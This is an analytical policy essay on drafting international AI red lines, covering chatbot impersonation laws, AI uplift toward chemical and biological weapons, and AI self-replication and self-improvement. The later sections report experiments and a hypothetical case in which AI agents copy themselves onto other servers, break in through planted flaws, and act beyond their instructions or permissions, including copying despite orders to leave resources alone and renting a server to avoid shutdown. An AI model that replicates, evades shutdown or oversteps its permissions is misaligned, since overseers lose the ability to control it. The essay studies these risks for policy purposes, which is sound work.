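Enforcement of Article 50 has barely begun. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. But Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) found in July that most member states were not on track to appoint the responsible authorities by the August deadline. For now, the best evidence about the wording is the Commission's guidelines, which take about ten pages to explain a duty that the Act states in a paragraph. Much of the explanation covers what counts as direct interaction, who the average person is and when it is obvious that a person is dealing with an AI. The guidelines explain the basic act, talking to someone without revealing that one is an AI, much more briefly.

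California has had a bot law for seven years, but no prominent case has established how a prosecutor would prove all the intentions it requires. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), which would have amended the law, stalled in committee. The state's later laws are easier to apply. The companion law replaced the test of the operator's intent with a test of what a reasonable person would believe, and the customer-service law flatly banned claiming that a chatbot is human. A transcript can settle whether a chatbot made that claim, without an inquiry into its owner's intent.

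Even when a law bans impersonating real people, whom it covers can be disputed. In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. Steven Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, faced charges including impersonating a candidate. The Associated Press reported that the defence disputed this charge because the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not registered as a candidate in that primary. A jury acquitted Kramer of all charges in June 2025. Juries do not give reasons, so the definition may not have decided the case, but the defence could use Biden's failure to register only because the offence was limited to impersonating "candidates". The Federal Communications Commission separately fined Kramer $6 million under rules against falsifying caller ID, which applied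 regardless of whose voice the calls imitated.

### Whether the line belongs on the list

The main objection to this red line is that it is clear but not important enough. Red lines are meant for dangers that are unacceptable under any circumstances, and a shop's undisclosed chatbot is far less dangerous than a machine that can launch nuclear missiles. Impersonation is not among the six risks that kept coming up in the Global Call's workshops. The EU left undisclosed chatbots off its list of prohibited AI practices and put them in a separate category with a duty of transparency. It also lets police use undercover AI agents, so even the jurisdiction with the most detailed rule does not treat impersonation as unacceptable in all circumstances.

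One reply is that the harm comes from AI systems posing as humans in large numbers. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (2023) that such systems resemble forged banknotes. A single forgery does little damage, but enough of them would destroy the trust on which a currency depends. Mass manipulation, one of the six workshop risks, would also be harder if every automated account had to identify itself. The Commission's reasons for the disclosure duties include manipulation at scale and fraud.

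The organisers also describe red lines as the "lowest common denominator on which states can agree". A red line on impersonation fits that description well, since China and the EU have both adopted disclosure rules while their governments remain far apart on autonomous weapons. Agreeing on a modest rule could give negotiators practice with AI definitions before they reach the harder ones.

These replies are a good argument for an international disclosure rule, but a weaker one for treating every breach as a catastrophe. The people most likely to run fake accounts for political manipulation are also the least likely to label them as AI, and Dennett's comparison depends on states catching the forgers. A treaty could put the general duty to disclose in an ordinary regulatory chapter, enforced with fines, and reserve its absolute prohibitions for something narrower, such as an AI system denying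 that it is one when a person asks. Even that would forbid an AI agent working undercover for the police from keeping its cover when asked. Governments would have to give up such agents or write an exception for them, and the exception would mean the prohibition was no longer absolute.

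## AI help with weapons of mass destruction

A red line on AI help with biological or chemical weapons can borrow its definitions of those weapons from the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Nearly every state belongs to both. But neither treaty limits how much help a general-purpose product may give to someone who misuses it, and that limit is the hard part to define.

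### What the conventions already prohibit

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans items by their intended purpose instead of listing every forbidden item, an approach called the general-purpose criterion. Under Article II, toxic chemicals and their ingredients are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes are law enforcement, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not rely on toxicity, and peaceful uses such as industry and medicine. For example, chlorine kills people who inhale enough of it, but it also disinfects drinking water, so the criterion lets waterworks use it while banning armies from using it as a weapon.

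Intentions are hard to prove, so the article also requires the type and quantity of a chemical to fit its stated purpose, which inspectors can check. A laboratory that tests gas masks can justify a small flask of nerve agent, but not a warehouse full of it. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, a guide for the public, calls this requirement the principle of consistency. The Biological Weapons Convention applies the same test to germs and toxins, although it has no inspectors.

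The chemical convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors check. Under the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, a chemical can go on Schedule 1 if, for example, it closely resembles a poison already listed there and has little or no permitted use. But the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to the annex as reproduced by the Parliament of Canada. A newly invented poison that is on no schedule is still a chemical weapon if somebody makes it to hurt people.

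The ban therefore covers new poisons designed by an AI system, but inspections may not. In OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a working group of scientific advisers warns that thousands of chemicals related to known warfare agents may be about as lethal but fall outside current controls.

The convention's first article forbids states to develop, make, hold or use chemical weapons "under any circumstances", the same absolute standard the Global Call sets for red lines. It also forbids them "to assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty prohibits, according to *Fundamental Provisions* by NACWC, India's national authority for the convention. "In any way" is broad enough to include software. Parties must also make these acts crimes for people on their territory, so anyone there who uses a chatbot to make a nerve agent for an attack already commits a crime.

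The Biological Weapons Convention is a little weaker on assistance than the Chemical Weapons Convention. It forbids giving biological weapons to any recipient, but its ban on assistance mentions only states, groups of states and international organisations. Negotiators could close that gap by using the word "anyone", as the chemical convention does.

### What is left for a new red line

These bans depend on purpose. A company that sells a general chatbot intends it for tasks such as writing essays and code. If a customer uses it to make a weapon, the customer has broken the law, but the company probably has not, just as the publisher of a chemistry textbook would not have. This red line would add a limit on systems that could help make a weapon, whatever their makers intended.

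The general-purpose criterion cannot easily supply that limit. Suppose a treaty banned AI systems unless their makers intended them for permitted purposes and their abilities fitted those purposes. The intention test would exempt almost every commercial model, and the ability test would need an equivalent of quantity, which general models don't have. Inspectors can see that a warehouse holds too much nerve agent for testing gas masks, but a model that can explain poisoning to a doctor uses much the same knowledge a poisoner would want.

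The criterion works better for specialised models. The OPCW working group cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers adjusted a commercial drug-discovery model so that it proposed tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity. Few people outside defence and safety research have a legitimate use for a model tuned this way, so its type is some evidence of its purpose.

A limit on abilities also needs an exemption for defence. The same working group recommends that the OPCW's staff explore AI tools that look for new ways of making known warfare agents, so that the organisation can prepare for them. The chemical convention permits this as a protective purpose. The Global Call's wording has no exemption for defence, so the OPCW might violate it by deploying such a tool. Drafters could fix this by copying the convention's list of permitted purposes.

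The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" causes a different problem because it includes nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states and forbids them to help others acquire such weapons, but it does not forbid them to develop their own. Read literally, a ban on AI systems that help anyone develop weapons of mass destruction would stop an American weapons laboratory from using AI in its warhead work. The five states would be unlikely to accept that. A ban limited to help that treaties already forbid would avoid this dispute but would be weaker.

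### The verbs and thresholds on offer

The Global Call for AI Red Lines would ban the deployment of AI systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction". To facilitate something is to make it easier, and a search engine or a translation program can do that. The ban as worded would cover nearly every capable model.

The IDAIS statement is narrower, holding that no system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design" such weapons. "Increase" implies a comparison, but the statement doesn't give a baseline. Design is also only one step in making a weapon. Someone reproducing a known virus has nothing to design, because the difficulty lies in the laboratory work. A model that guided a beginner through that work might not cross the IDAIS line, but one that designed a new toxin for an expert would, even if nobody could make the toxin.

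Both texts also mention AI systems that "violate" the two conventions. Only a state can violate a treaty, so the drafters would have to bar AI systems from doing what the conventions forbid states to do.

Participants at The Future Society's London meeting discussed a third wording, which would forbid AI systems from producing responses with information that can assist malicious actors in developing these weapons. This is closer to a conduct rule, because an investigator can read a response. But "can assist" sets no minimum amount of help. The participants suggested blocking formulas that people could use to make chemical weapons, which could include the formula for chlorine that schoolchildren learn.

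AI developers have written more specific thresholds into their safety policies. The last three rows of the table paraphrase the main ones as of 2025.

| Wording | Who is helped | Starting skill | Towards which step | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Anyone | Not stated | Development | Not stated |
| IDAIS | "Actors" | Not stated | Design | Not stated |
| The Future Society's participants | Malicious actors | Not stated | Development | Not stated |
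| Anthropic | Individuals or groups | Basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining a weapon, and using it | Not stated in the threshold |
| OpenAI | Novices | Basic training in a relevant field | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Not stated | Any step that adds severe expected harm | Not stated in the threshold |

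All three companies describe who is being helped, which matters because the same model may greatly expand what a student can do and add almost nothing for a professor. But the companies describe different people. A wealthy cult with no scientists, for example, has plenty of resources but little skill, so it might count under OpenAI's threshold but not under Google DeepMind's.

OpenAI compares each model with a fixed 2021 baseline, so small gains from successive releases add up. If testers instead compared each new model with whatever was already available, including last year's models, each release might add too little to cross the threshold, even as the total help kept growing. But after some years, every model on the market may exceed a threshold based on 2021, including small models that add nothing to what people already have. The threshold would then no longer distinguish dangerous releases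 from harmless ones.

Google DeepMind's threshold refers to expected harm, which a trial cannot measure directly. Someone has to multiply the trial's result by estimates of how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage they would do. This resembles the calculation that Saltini and Pan propose for accidental nuclear launch, and its inputs are just as hard to check.

None of the three thresholds quantifies the help required. Anthropic's refers to "significant" help and OpenAI's to "meaningful" help. The Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign accepts that the companies' definitions would need to be harmonised and strengthened. Companies also revise these policies often, so a treaty that simply referred to the policies would let companies change their own limits.

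### What trials of uplift have found

Researchers can measure uplift in much the same way as the effect of a drug. They randomly give an AI system to some participants, leave the rest with baseline tools, and compare how well the two groups do at the same task. The task has to be a safe substitute for making a weapon.

Most public trials have scored written plans. OpenAI published one in January 2024 in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. Anthropic reported a much larger effect in May 2025. Participants spent up to two days drafting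 a plan to acquire a biological weapon, and those with its model Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such help carries over into a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who worked in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The study's five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and they had to work out which materials to ask for.

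The researchers assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 used the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen out dangerous requests.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
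| Completed cell culture, those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Four people in the AI group succeeded at the three core tasks, the main outcome, compared with five in the other group, a difference too small to mean much. For cell culture, one of the core tasks, the result depended on which participants were counted. The AI group's advantage just missed the usual standard of statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059) but met it among those who attended nearly every session (P = 0.025). A treaty that relied on such a trial would have to settle in advance how to count people who drop out.

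Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

The trial was too small to answer its main question. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but far fewer did. At the success rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is reasonable evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it does little to show that the models gave no dangerous help. It also doesn't cover the much stronger models released since.

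### Why written tests and laboratory trials disagree

On written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, the leading models of that period already outscored experts. Hong and colleagues suggest that one reason the models helped beginners less than these scores would imply is that experts write the tests in precise technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In the DNA-assembly task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and reagents, and the AI group asked for the right materials no more often than the internet group.

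Some of the skill is also hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample sterile.

The participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. But those who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so more use would probably not have closed the gap. Better training might have closed it. All participants had only four hours of instruction in using AI and could not use the models outside laboratory hours, limits that someone determined to build a weapon would not have to observe.

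Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be for a real attacker. The organisers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. A laboratory trial can therefore overstate or understate what a real attacker could do. Unlike a written test of the model's knowledge, it measures what a particular group of people managed to do with the model in eight weeks.

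As laboratories become automated, a model's written knowledge may become a better guide to what its user can achieve, because robots can supply the manual skill. The OPCW working group describes commercial "cloud laboratories", where customers send instructions over the internet and robots do the physical work, and cites a study that identified 15 organisations offering this. The uplift from a model would then depend partly on factors outside the model, namely which laboratory services exist and whether they check their customers.

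### One trial with several answers

Suppose a treaty bans "substantial uplift" and defines it as at least doubling a person's chance of success at a safe substitute task. Testers run a trial with 400 beginners and 400 trained biologists, and assign 100 from each group to each of four sets of tools. These numbers are invented.

| Tools, in addition to the internet | Beginners who succeed | Biologists who succeed |
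|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Last year's free model | 15 of 100 | 48 of 100 |
| New model, safeguards on | 10 of 100 | 42 of 100 |
| New model, safeguards off | 24 of 100 | 56 of 100 |

With its safeguards off, the new model triples the beginners' success rate compared with no AI, from 8 to 24, which puts it over the line. Compared with last year's free model, it raises the rate from 15 to 24, a factor of 1.6, which puts it under the line. With the safeguards on, it raises the rate by a factor of 1.25 compared with no AI. The new model never comes close to doubling the biologists' success rate, even with its safeguards off, because 40 of them succeed without any AI.

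Whether the model crosses the line also depends on the treaty's use of a ratio rather than a difference. Without safeguards, the model adds 16 successes per 100 people among both beginners and biologists, so it would cross a line set at 15 extra successes per 100 for either group. The additional biologists who succeed might even be more dangerous than the additional beginners, since they are probably better able to finish the steps that the trial left out.

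With 100 people in each group, the trial also has a wide margin of error. The tripling among beginners has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.4 to 6.4, so although the best estimate is above the line, the true figure could be below it.

A single task raises the same difficulty as the verb "design". If making something takes five steps and a beginner has a 60% chance of completing each, the chance of completing all five is about 8%. If AI raises the chance at each step to 70%, the overall chance rises to about 17%. The uplift is a factor of 1.17 on each step and more than 2 on the whole process. Drafters would have to specify which uplift they mean.

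"Substantial uplift" can therefore have a definite meaning, but only if the text specifies the baseline, the users, the state of the safeguards, the task and how the result is calculated. No proposed red line does this yet. Users can remove the safeguards from models whose weights anyone can download, so the row without safeguards is the relevant one for those models.

### When a developer cannot rule the threshold out

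Developers have already had to act on unclear evidence. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against biological and chemical misuse. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the company's threshold, but could no longer clearly rule this out, partly because of the 2.5-fold uplift in its planning trial. Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as highly capable in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said it was doing so as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

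This standard puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the IDAIS signatories wanted. In a treaty, it would have the advantage of rewarding good testing. A small trial has a wide margin of error, so a developer that ran one would struggle to rule out that its model exceeded the threshold, and the stricter duties would apply. If regulators instead had to prove that the model exceeded the threshold, the developer would benefit from running a trial too small to prove anything.

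A rule that requires developers to "rule out" uplift must also specify how much. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate had an upper limit of 2.62, so those models would have passed a rule that required developers to exclude a tripling of success, at least for the typical task, but not one that required them to exclude a doubling. Negotiators would have to agree on the level of uplift, the degree of confidence, and how hard testers must try to draw out a model's abilities.

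Laboratory trials are also slow. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the eight weeks of the trial, and the results appeared six months after it ended. A treaty that required a laboratory trial before each release would make developers wait for months. If it accepted trials of earlier models instead, the evidence would always concern a weaker model than the one on sale. Written tests are quicker, but they would probably put every leading model over the red line, since these models already outscore experts.

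For that reason, "cannot rule out" would work poorly as the trigger for an absolute prohibition. It would ban models because of doubt alone, including many that are harmless and useful to medicine, and governments would be under pressure to conclude that the risk had been ruled out. It is much more promising as a trigger for safeguards, which is how Anthropic and OpenAI have used it; neither withheld its model. A treaty could require anyone who cannot rule out the agreed level of uplift to apply specified protections, and prohibit release without them. The red line would then be an identifiable act, releasing a model without the protections, although the treaty would have to define which protections are adequate.

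A treaty could already ban building or supplying an AI system for the purpose of making chemical or biological weapons. The ban would mostly restate existing law, but it would remove any doubt that software counts as assistance.

### Who should write the definition

The Global Call's organisers want experts and diplomats in each field to draft the proposals. As an example, they cite the OPCW working group's report, which they describe as the start of a list of possible misuse risks. The group in fact recommends that the OPCW draw up a list of indicators that national authorities could use to recognise misuse. Its examples include making toxic chemicals "without legitimate context", unusual queries to software that plans chemical syntheses, and anonymous access for sensitive questions.

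Such indicators could justify investigating a user, but they don't set limits on a system's capabilities, and none of the report's 16 recommendations proposes a prohibition. The group acknowledges that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, though it thinks the organisation could contribute to certification standards.

There is still a good case for involving these experts, because they know which information is already in textbooks and which would help an attacker. The Future Society's participants wanted them to turn that knowledge into terms that developers can use in safety filters. The working group also shows that such cooperation is possible. Its 15 members represented 14 states and agreed on their findings by consensus. The group received funding from the European Union and the United States, and China hosted a meeting.

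Several of the London participants would go further and ask courts to apply the existing conventions to AI, because a new treaty might be weaker. That could work for deliberate assistance, since a court could reasonably hold that "in any way" includes supplying a model. But a court could not derive a permitted level of uplift from a convention that doesn't mention one.

Knowing about weapons is also different from knowing what beginners can do with AI. Before the laboratory trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but only about 7% and 5% did. Experts had also suggested that cell culture would be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Chemists and biologists would need to work with people who run trials, and the biological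 convention has no body like the OPCW to bring them together.

Defining this red line precisely creates a security risk that does not arise with chatbots that pose as people. A public list of the questions a model must never answer would show attackers which questions matter. Negotiators could publish the level of uplift and the design of the trial while keeping the tasks confidential. Governments without access to the tasks would then know where the line was, but would have to rely on others to determine which models had crossed it.

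## Self-replication and self-improvement without human approval

The red line on self-replication depends on what an AI system can do without human help, unlike the red line on weapons of mass destruction, which depends on how much a system helps a person. The Global Call for AI Red Lines would prohibit developing and deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The IDAIS line also applies to what a system can do, but it requires human assistance as well as approval, and it covers both exact copies and "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

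Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether AI systems can already replicate themselves. Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of replication, even though replication looks easier to define than self-improvement, as predicted in the article on the OECD's website.

### The steps of replication

A current AI system consists of a model and the software around it. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which developers produce by training. The surrounding software lets the model run commands and use other programs. To replicate, the system has to complete four steps:

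1. It obtains a copy of the weights.
2. It obtains computing power to run them on.
3. It starts a working copy.
4. It persists, meaning that the copy keeps running when people try to shut it down.

The difficulty of the first step depends on who holds the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model such as Alibaba's Qwen, so a system built on one doesn't need to steal them. The weights of Claude or GPT sit on their developers' servers, and a system built on either would have to get them past the company's security. If a thief published those weights, the system would be much closer to replicating, even though the model itself hadn't changed. A limit on this ability is therefore partly a security requirement for the developer.

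### Why two groups reached opposite verdicts

In December 2024, computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed that AI had crossed this line. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) counted a replication as successful if a running system created a separate one that had the same functions and kept running. They told each system to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device" and then left it alone. A system built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials, one built on Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in five, and neither ever refused. In one failed trial, the system identified a possible technical conflict and shut down the server that ran its own model.

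A larger follow-up study by the same group, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), found that 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves, including some built on models small enough to run on a personal computer.

The 2024 set-up removed most of the obstacles that a runaway system would face. The researchers ordered the system to copy itself, put the weights in its own folder and supplied hardware with room for two copies. Nobody tried to stop it. An earlier trial between two machines also worked, but both were on the laboratory's own network. The experiment therefore tested the third step thoroughly but barely tested the others.

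The Fudan group reasonably objected to how OpenAI and Google had tested for self-replication. The two companies had measured separate related skills, such as installing an openly available model, and had reported that their systems were far from replicating. The group argued that installing another model is less dangerous than creating a full copy, because only the full copy could go on to replicate again.

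In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute extended the approach of testing skills separately with RepliBench, which tests whether a model can obtain resources, get weights out of a protected location, start a copy and keep it running. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. A model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts would meet this standard (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). RepliBench also never required a model to complete all the steps in a row.

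In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) compared RepliBench with the second Fudan study and judged both to be reasonable measures of replication, with some weaknesses in coverage and realism. They read the Fudan results as weak evidence that AI systems can replicate and the RepliBench results as weak evidence that they can't, so they rated the question "speculative". Their review covers systems only up to mid-2025.

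The models that passed the Fudan test were generally weaker than the ones OpenAI and Google had cleared, so model strength can't explain the disagreement. The Fudan group tested whether a system that already has its weights and a machine can start a working copy. RepliBench tested whether a system has the skills it would need to escape and survive. The results are compatible, because a system may be able to do the first and not yet the second. A treaty that prohibited "replicating" without specifying which it meant would let both sides claim that the evidence supports them.

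### The results of 2026

By May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) had combined several of the steps in one experiment, which required each system to break into another server before copying itself there. A system built on a fairly small Qwen model succeeded in 33% of the runs in which it did not refuse. In a longer test, the researchers gave one instruction to a system on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next one spread to India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped the test.

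Each test server had a single, fairly easy security flaw and no defences, so the result does not show that a system could spread through well-protected networks or survive once somebody noticed it.

| Test | Obtaining the weights | Obtaining computing power | Starting a working copy | Persisting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | Supplied | Supplied | Tested | One staged shutdown |
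| RepliBench, 2025 | Tested separately | Tested separately | Tested separately | Tested separately |
| Air and colleagues, 2026 | Supplied on the first machine | Tested on servers with planted flaws | Tested | Not tested |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the study's highest score, which is also the hardest to classify. It completed the task in 81% of runs, compared with 6% for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. Claude has no access to its own weights, so the researchers had it install a Qwen model instead. The Global Call's wording requires a system to replicate "itself", which Claude did not do. The IDAIS text also covers new systems of similar or greater ability, but the Qwen model scored only 19% on the same task, so it was probably not similar enough. Neither text seems to cover an AI system that breaks into a server and leaves a different AI system running there, although that may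 be about as dangerous as an AI system copying itself.

A dispute in October 2026 was also partly about definitions. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) reported experiments at Anthropic on cheap devices such as Android TV boxes. They concluded that small models may be months away from being able to replicate on such hardware. In their main test, a system directed by the open-weight model GLM-5.2 spread across all eight simulated devices in four of five trials. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) summarises the objections. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, wrote that the experiments involved no self-replication, hacking or agency.

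Kurtzer was right about self-replication if the Fudan definition applies. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small for it, so none of them got a working copy of the system directing the copying. The devices also had an open connection that needed no password, and Zhou and Freeman called the result an upper bound on real-world success. But their warning was about what small models may do soon, and the critics' point about the definition does not refute it.

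Another of their experiments raises the question of what counts as a working copy. They split a model across 15 TV boxes, where it produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, so a 200-token paragraph would take about eight and a half minutes. The copy has the same functions as the original but would be too slow for most purposes. It might still be good enough for a system whose only aim was to keep spreading.

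### What "capable of" would prohibit

A ban on replicating without approval would not cover Air and colleagues' experiment, because they told the systems to replicate. A ban on systems capable of replicating might cover every successful model in the study, and Alibaba could be in breach for having developed them. Drafters who want the wider ban would have to settle several points missing from both texts.

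A red line on self-replication has to specify what success rate counts as the ability to self-replicate. A system that copies itself in only 6% of attempts could still succeed by trying many times. The red line also has to specify how to count refusals. The larger Qwen model in the study refused in 77 of 124 runs and succeeded in nine, which is 19% of the runs without a refusal but only 7% of all runs. A rule on ability should probably use the higher figure, since users can often find a wording that a model accepts, or retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing.

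The phrase "without explicit human authorization" is also ambiguous. It could describe a system that would copy itself on its own initiative. Air and colleagues call this propensity and distinguish it from capability, which is all their experiment measured. The phrase could also describe a system with nothing to stop it from copying itself if it tried. This second reading gives developers something definite to build, a lock that only a person can open, like the code lock on a nuclear weapon. But a software lock works only while the developer controls the system, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the lock.

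Adding "assistance" makes the IDAIS line stricter and easier to test. A system crosses it if it can copy or improve itself without help once a person has approved. The Fudan systems copied themselves this way, so they crossed the IDAIS line even though the researchers had approved every copy. Under the Global Call's wording, the same trials show a violation only if one assumes that the systems could have copied themselves without being asked.

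It is also unclear who would be responsible. Meta and Alibaba trained the models in the 2024 study, but the Fudan researchers added the software that let the models run commands. A model without such software can't copy anything. The Global Call prohibits "development" and has no exemption for research, so the Fudan group may have broken the red line by building the systems it tested. Drafters would need to exempt tests on isolated machines.

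The companies' safety policies offer little help in defining a red line on replication. The Global Call's organisers say these policies are starting to put red lines on behaviour into practice, but the companies have been giving replication less weight. Anthropic's policy originally listed autonomous replication as an ability that triggers stricter safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, the company downgraded it in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026, while OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up releases.

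### Copying that companies want

Much copying of AI systems is routine, and a workable definition has to exclude it. For example, coding agents regularly start sub-agents, such as one to write tests and another to write documentation. The sub-agents are usually further sessions of the same model on the same servers, so nobody copies the weights, and all the sessions end if the company switches the servers off. The Fudan definition doesn't count this as replication, because the sub-agents are not separate from the original. The IDAIS text is less clear, because each sub-agent is in some sense a new AI system of similar ability, and no person approved it individually.

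*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on AI agents, takes the opposite view from the Fudan group and treats both a sub-agent created for one task and a lasting copy as replication. It would allow either, but only if a registry records the new agent before it first acts. Cancelling the original agent's permission would then stop all its copies. The registration requirement is a conduct rule, and an unregistered copy is an identifiable breach of it. However, the scheme only works if agents create copies through software that the controls cover. An agent that moved the files another way would avoid the registry, and the paper acknowledges that the scheme needs further technical and legal layers.

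Automatic scaling in data centres is harder to classify. When traffic rises, ordinary software starts more copies of a chatbot. The chatbot isn't copying itself, because an engineer set the rule in advance. But companies can also let an AI agent manage the scaling. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which agents had to keep an online service fast under heavy load and weren't told to replicate. Claude Sonnet 4 and a Qwen2.5 model both copied themselves in all ten trials. Claude made 20 copies in total, never more than the task needed, while Qwen made 66 and exceeded the need every time.

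A capability threshold would treat these two models the same, since both replicated in every trial. The researchers therefore also measured needless copying, and Claude made no needless copies. In a further test, they forbade the agents to consume the data centre's resources. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet then stopped copying itself, but Claude Sonnet 4 still did so in every trial, again without making more copies than the task required. A red line against unauthorised copying would count each of those trials as a breach, even though a measure of needless copying would rate the model safe. Whether they were breaches is debatable, because the agents had conflicting orders to keep the service fast and to leave the resources alone.

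A quota would remove most of the doubt. If an operator authorises up to five copies on named machines, the sixth is a violation regardless of the agent's goal. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report that includes similar experiments, expresses particular concern about agents that disregard resource quotas or instructions not to spread.

Suppose an agent maintains a company's computers and backs up every disk each night, including the one that holds its own weights. Under the IDAIS text, the agent has made an exact copy of itself, but the Fudan definition doesn't count this as replication because a stored copy can't do anything until someone runs it. The Fudan definition gives the more sensible answer here, though a rule limited to running copies would also permit an agent to hide its weights on a stranger's server for later use.

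In the last case, a user tells an agent to keep a website online whatever happens. The agent discovers that the provider will switch off its machine at midnight, so it rents a server with the user's credit card and starts a copy of itself there. The user never mentioned copying, and permission for a task is not explicit permission for every step that might help. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes agents that exceeded their permission in practice. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent with a cybersecurity puzzle to solve took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet.

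A worse problem with authorisation is that the Global Call's text doesn't require the human who gives it to have any right to do so. A criminal who releases a self-copying AI system and orders it to spread has explicitly authorised it to replicate. The wording could therefore easily be read to leave out deliberate release by people, which Air and colleagues treat as one of the two main dangers of self-replication. Drafters could cover such releases by requiring authorisation from whoever controls the computers on which the copy will run.

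That requirement would also classify most of the other cases. Sub-agents, scaling and backups would be allowed because they stay on machines whose operator has agreed to them and can find and delete every copy. The copies in Air and colleagues' experiment would be unlawful on anyone else's servers. The agent that rented a server remains a borderline case because the hosting company agreed to rent out a machine but not to house that program. A separate rule requiring the agent's own operator to approve each new location would cover it.

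### What self-improvement means in an AI company

Replication at least produces a copy that someone can find, whereas self-improvement has no such obvious result and is already part of ordinary work at AI companies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's codebase, and that the company's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that run code and pass hours of work to other agents. It foresees a next stage, "closing the loop", in which agents could build and train models themselves.

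"Significantly" could refer to how much better the new system is or to how much of the work the AI did. A model might write nearly all the code for a successor that is hardly better, or contribute one small idea that makes a big difference. The figures from Anthropic measure the AI's share of the coding, and an eightfold increase in code does not mean the model is eight times as good. Small gains can also add up to a large one. Nobody would call a 5% increase in training speed significant, but ten separate improvements of that size make training about 63% faster.

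The word "themselves" in the Global Call's clause is a poor description of what people worry about. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Anthropic's concern that "each new version of Claude could be built by the version before it". Read literally, the clause might not apply to this, because a model that helps to train its successor does not change its own weights. But it might apply to an agent that saves notes on what went wrong so that it does better next time, which is harmless. The IDAIS text avoids the first problem by mentioning new systems of similar or greater abilities, though it would still need a test for which abilities count.

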